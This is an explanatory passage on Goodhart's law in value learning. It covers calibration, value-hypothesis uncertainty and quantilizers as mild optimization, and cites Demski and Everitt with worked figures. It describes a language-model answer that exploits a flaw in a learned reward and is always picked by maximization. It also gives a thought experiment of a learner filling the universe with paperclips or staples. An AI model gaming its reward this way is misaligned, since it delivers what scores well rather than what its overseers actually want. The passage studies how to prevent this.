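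In a forum post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws an earlier claim that this solves the problem. The learner needs calibrated estimates, meaning that nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them. For example, the drafts it expects to be worth 8 points should have an average real value of 8. A Bayesian learner is not guaranteed to be calibrated if the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Even a calibrated learner's estimates have been tested mostly on ordinary options, while a powerful search tends to select extreme ones.

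In the research group's simulations, when some options had much larger errors than others, real value at first rose with the score and then fell back toward the average, because a huge score usually meant a huge error. A learner that assumed errors of equal size would choose the options with those huge scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related results in which optimization stays useful if extreme real values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

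Spreading probability over many value hypotheses gives limited protection. A learner that assigns 20% probability to the true values will accept a loss of almost 4 points on them for every point it gains under all the others. Demski argues that, without further assumptions, a hypothesis needs more than half the probability to be guaranteed any influence on the learner's choices. For example, a system that is undecided between making paperclips and making staples has no reason to make some of each, and may fill the universe with whichever takes fewer resources to make.

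One reply to the post was that true values probably include steep losses when something essential is missing, which would outweigh modest gains elsewhere. Demski also expects hypotheses learned from the same feedback to agree on a lot, making it harder to satisfy most of them while ignoring one, but doubts that this is enough.

### Optimizing less

The learner can instead search less hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example in which a language model can produce three answers.

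| Answer | How often the model gives it | Real quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but exploits a flaw in the reward | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward ranks the two common answers correctly, but maximizing it always produces the bad answer. A quantilizer that samples from the model's normal output does much better. Average quality is 0.74 with no selection, 0.88 if the quantilizer samples from the top half, 0.80 if it samples from the top tenth, and 0.40 if it always takes the maximum.

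Choosing from the top tenth can make an answer at most ten times as likely as before, so it can multiply the expected harm by at most ten. This limit is reassuring only if the original model rarely does anything terrible.

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for robots with faulty sensors. If at most 0.1% of situations have faulty readings and good situations are plentiful, a quantilizer, which settles at random in one of the high-scoring situations, has an average regret of at most about 0.06, where an ordinary Bayesian robot could have a regret close to 1. They also tested this on a grid with several good squares worth 0.9 and one worthless square that gave a reading of 1. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on the worthless square and earned 0.009 per step. Quantilizers earned between 0.67 and 0.77, though their results varied widely from run to run. Randomness alone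 was not enough, since a learner that chose actions at random but favored higher-scoring ones earned 0.11.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about goals that people can specify only roughly. A sufficiently capable system that maximizes such a goal will cause a catastrophe unless people have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But if the system's capabilities are limited enough, some approximate goal leads to better results than today's, even when people have supplied little information.

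Milder optimization performs worse when the estimate was right. Demski finds it appealing that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder, by being more selective, as it becomes more certain about people's values. Demski offers this as an intuition, not a theorem, and the 2023 research group was still working on experiments to compare mild optimization with ordinary maximization.
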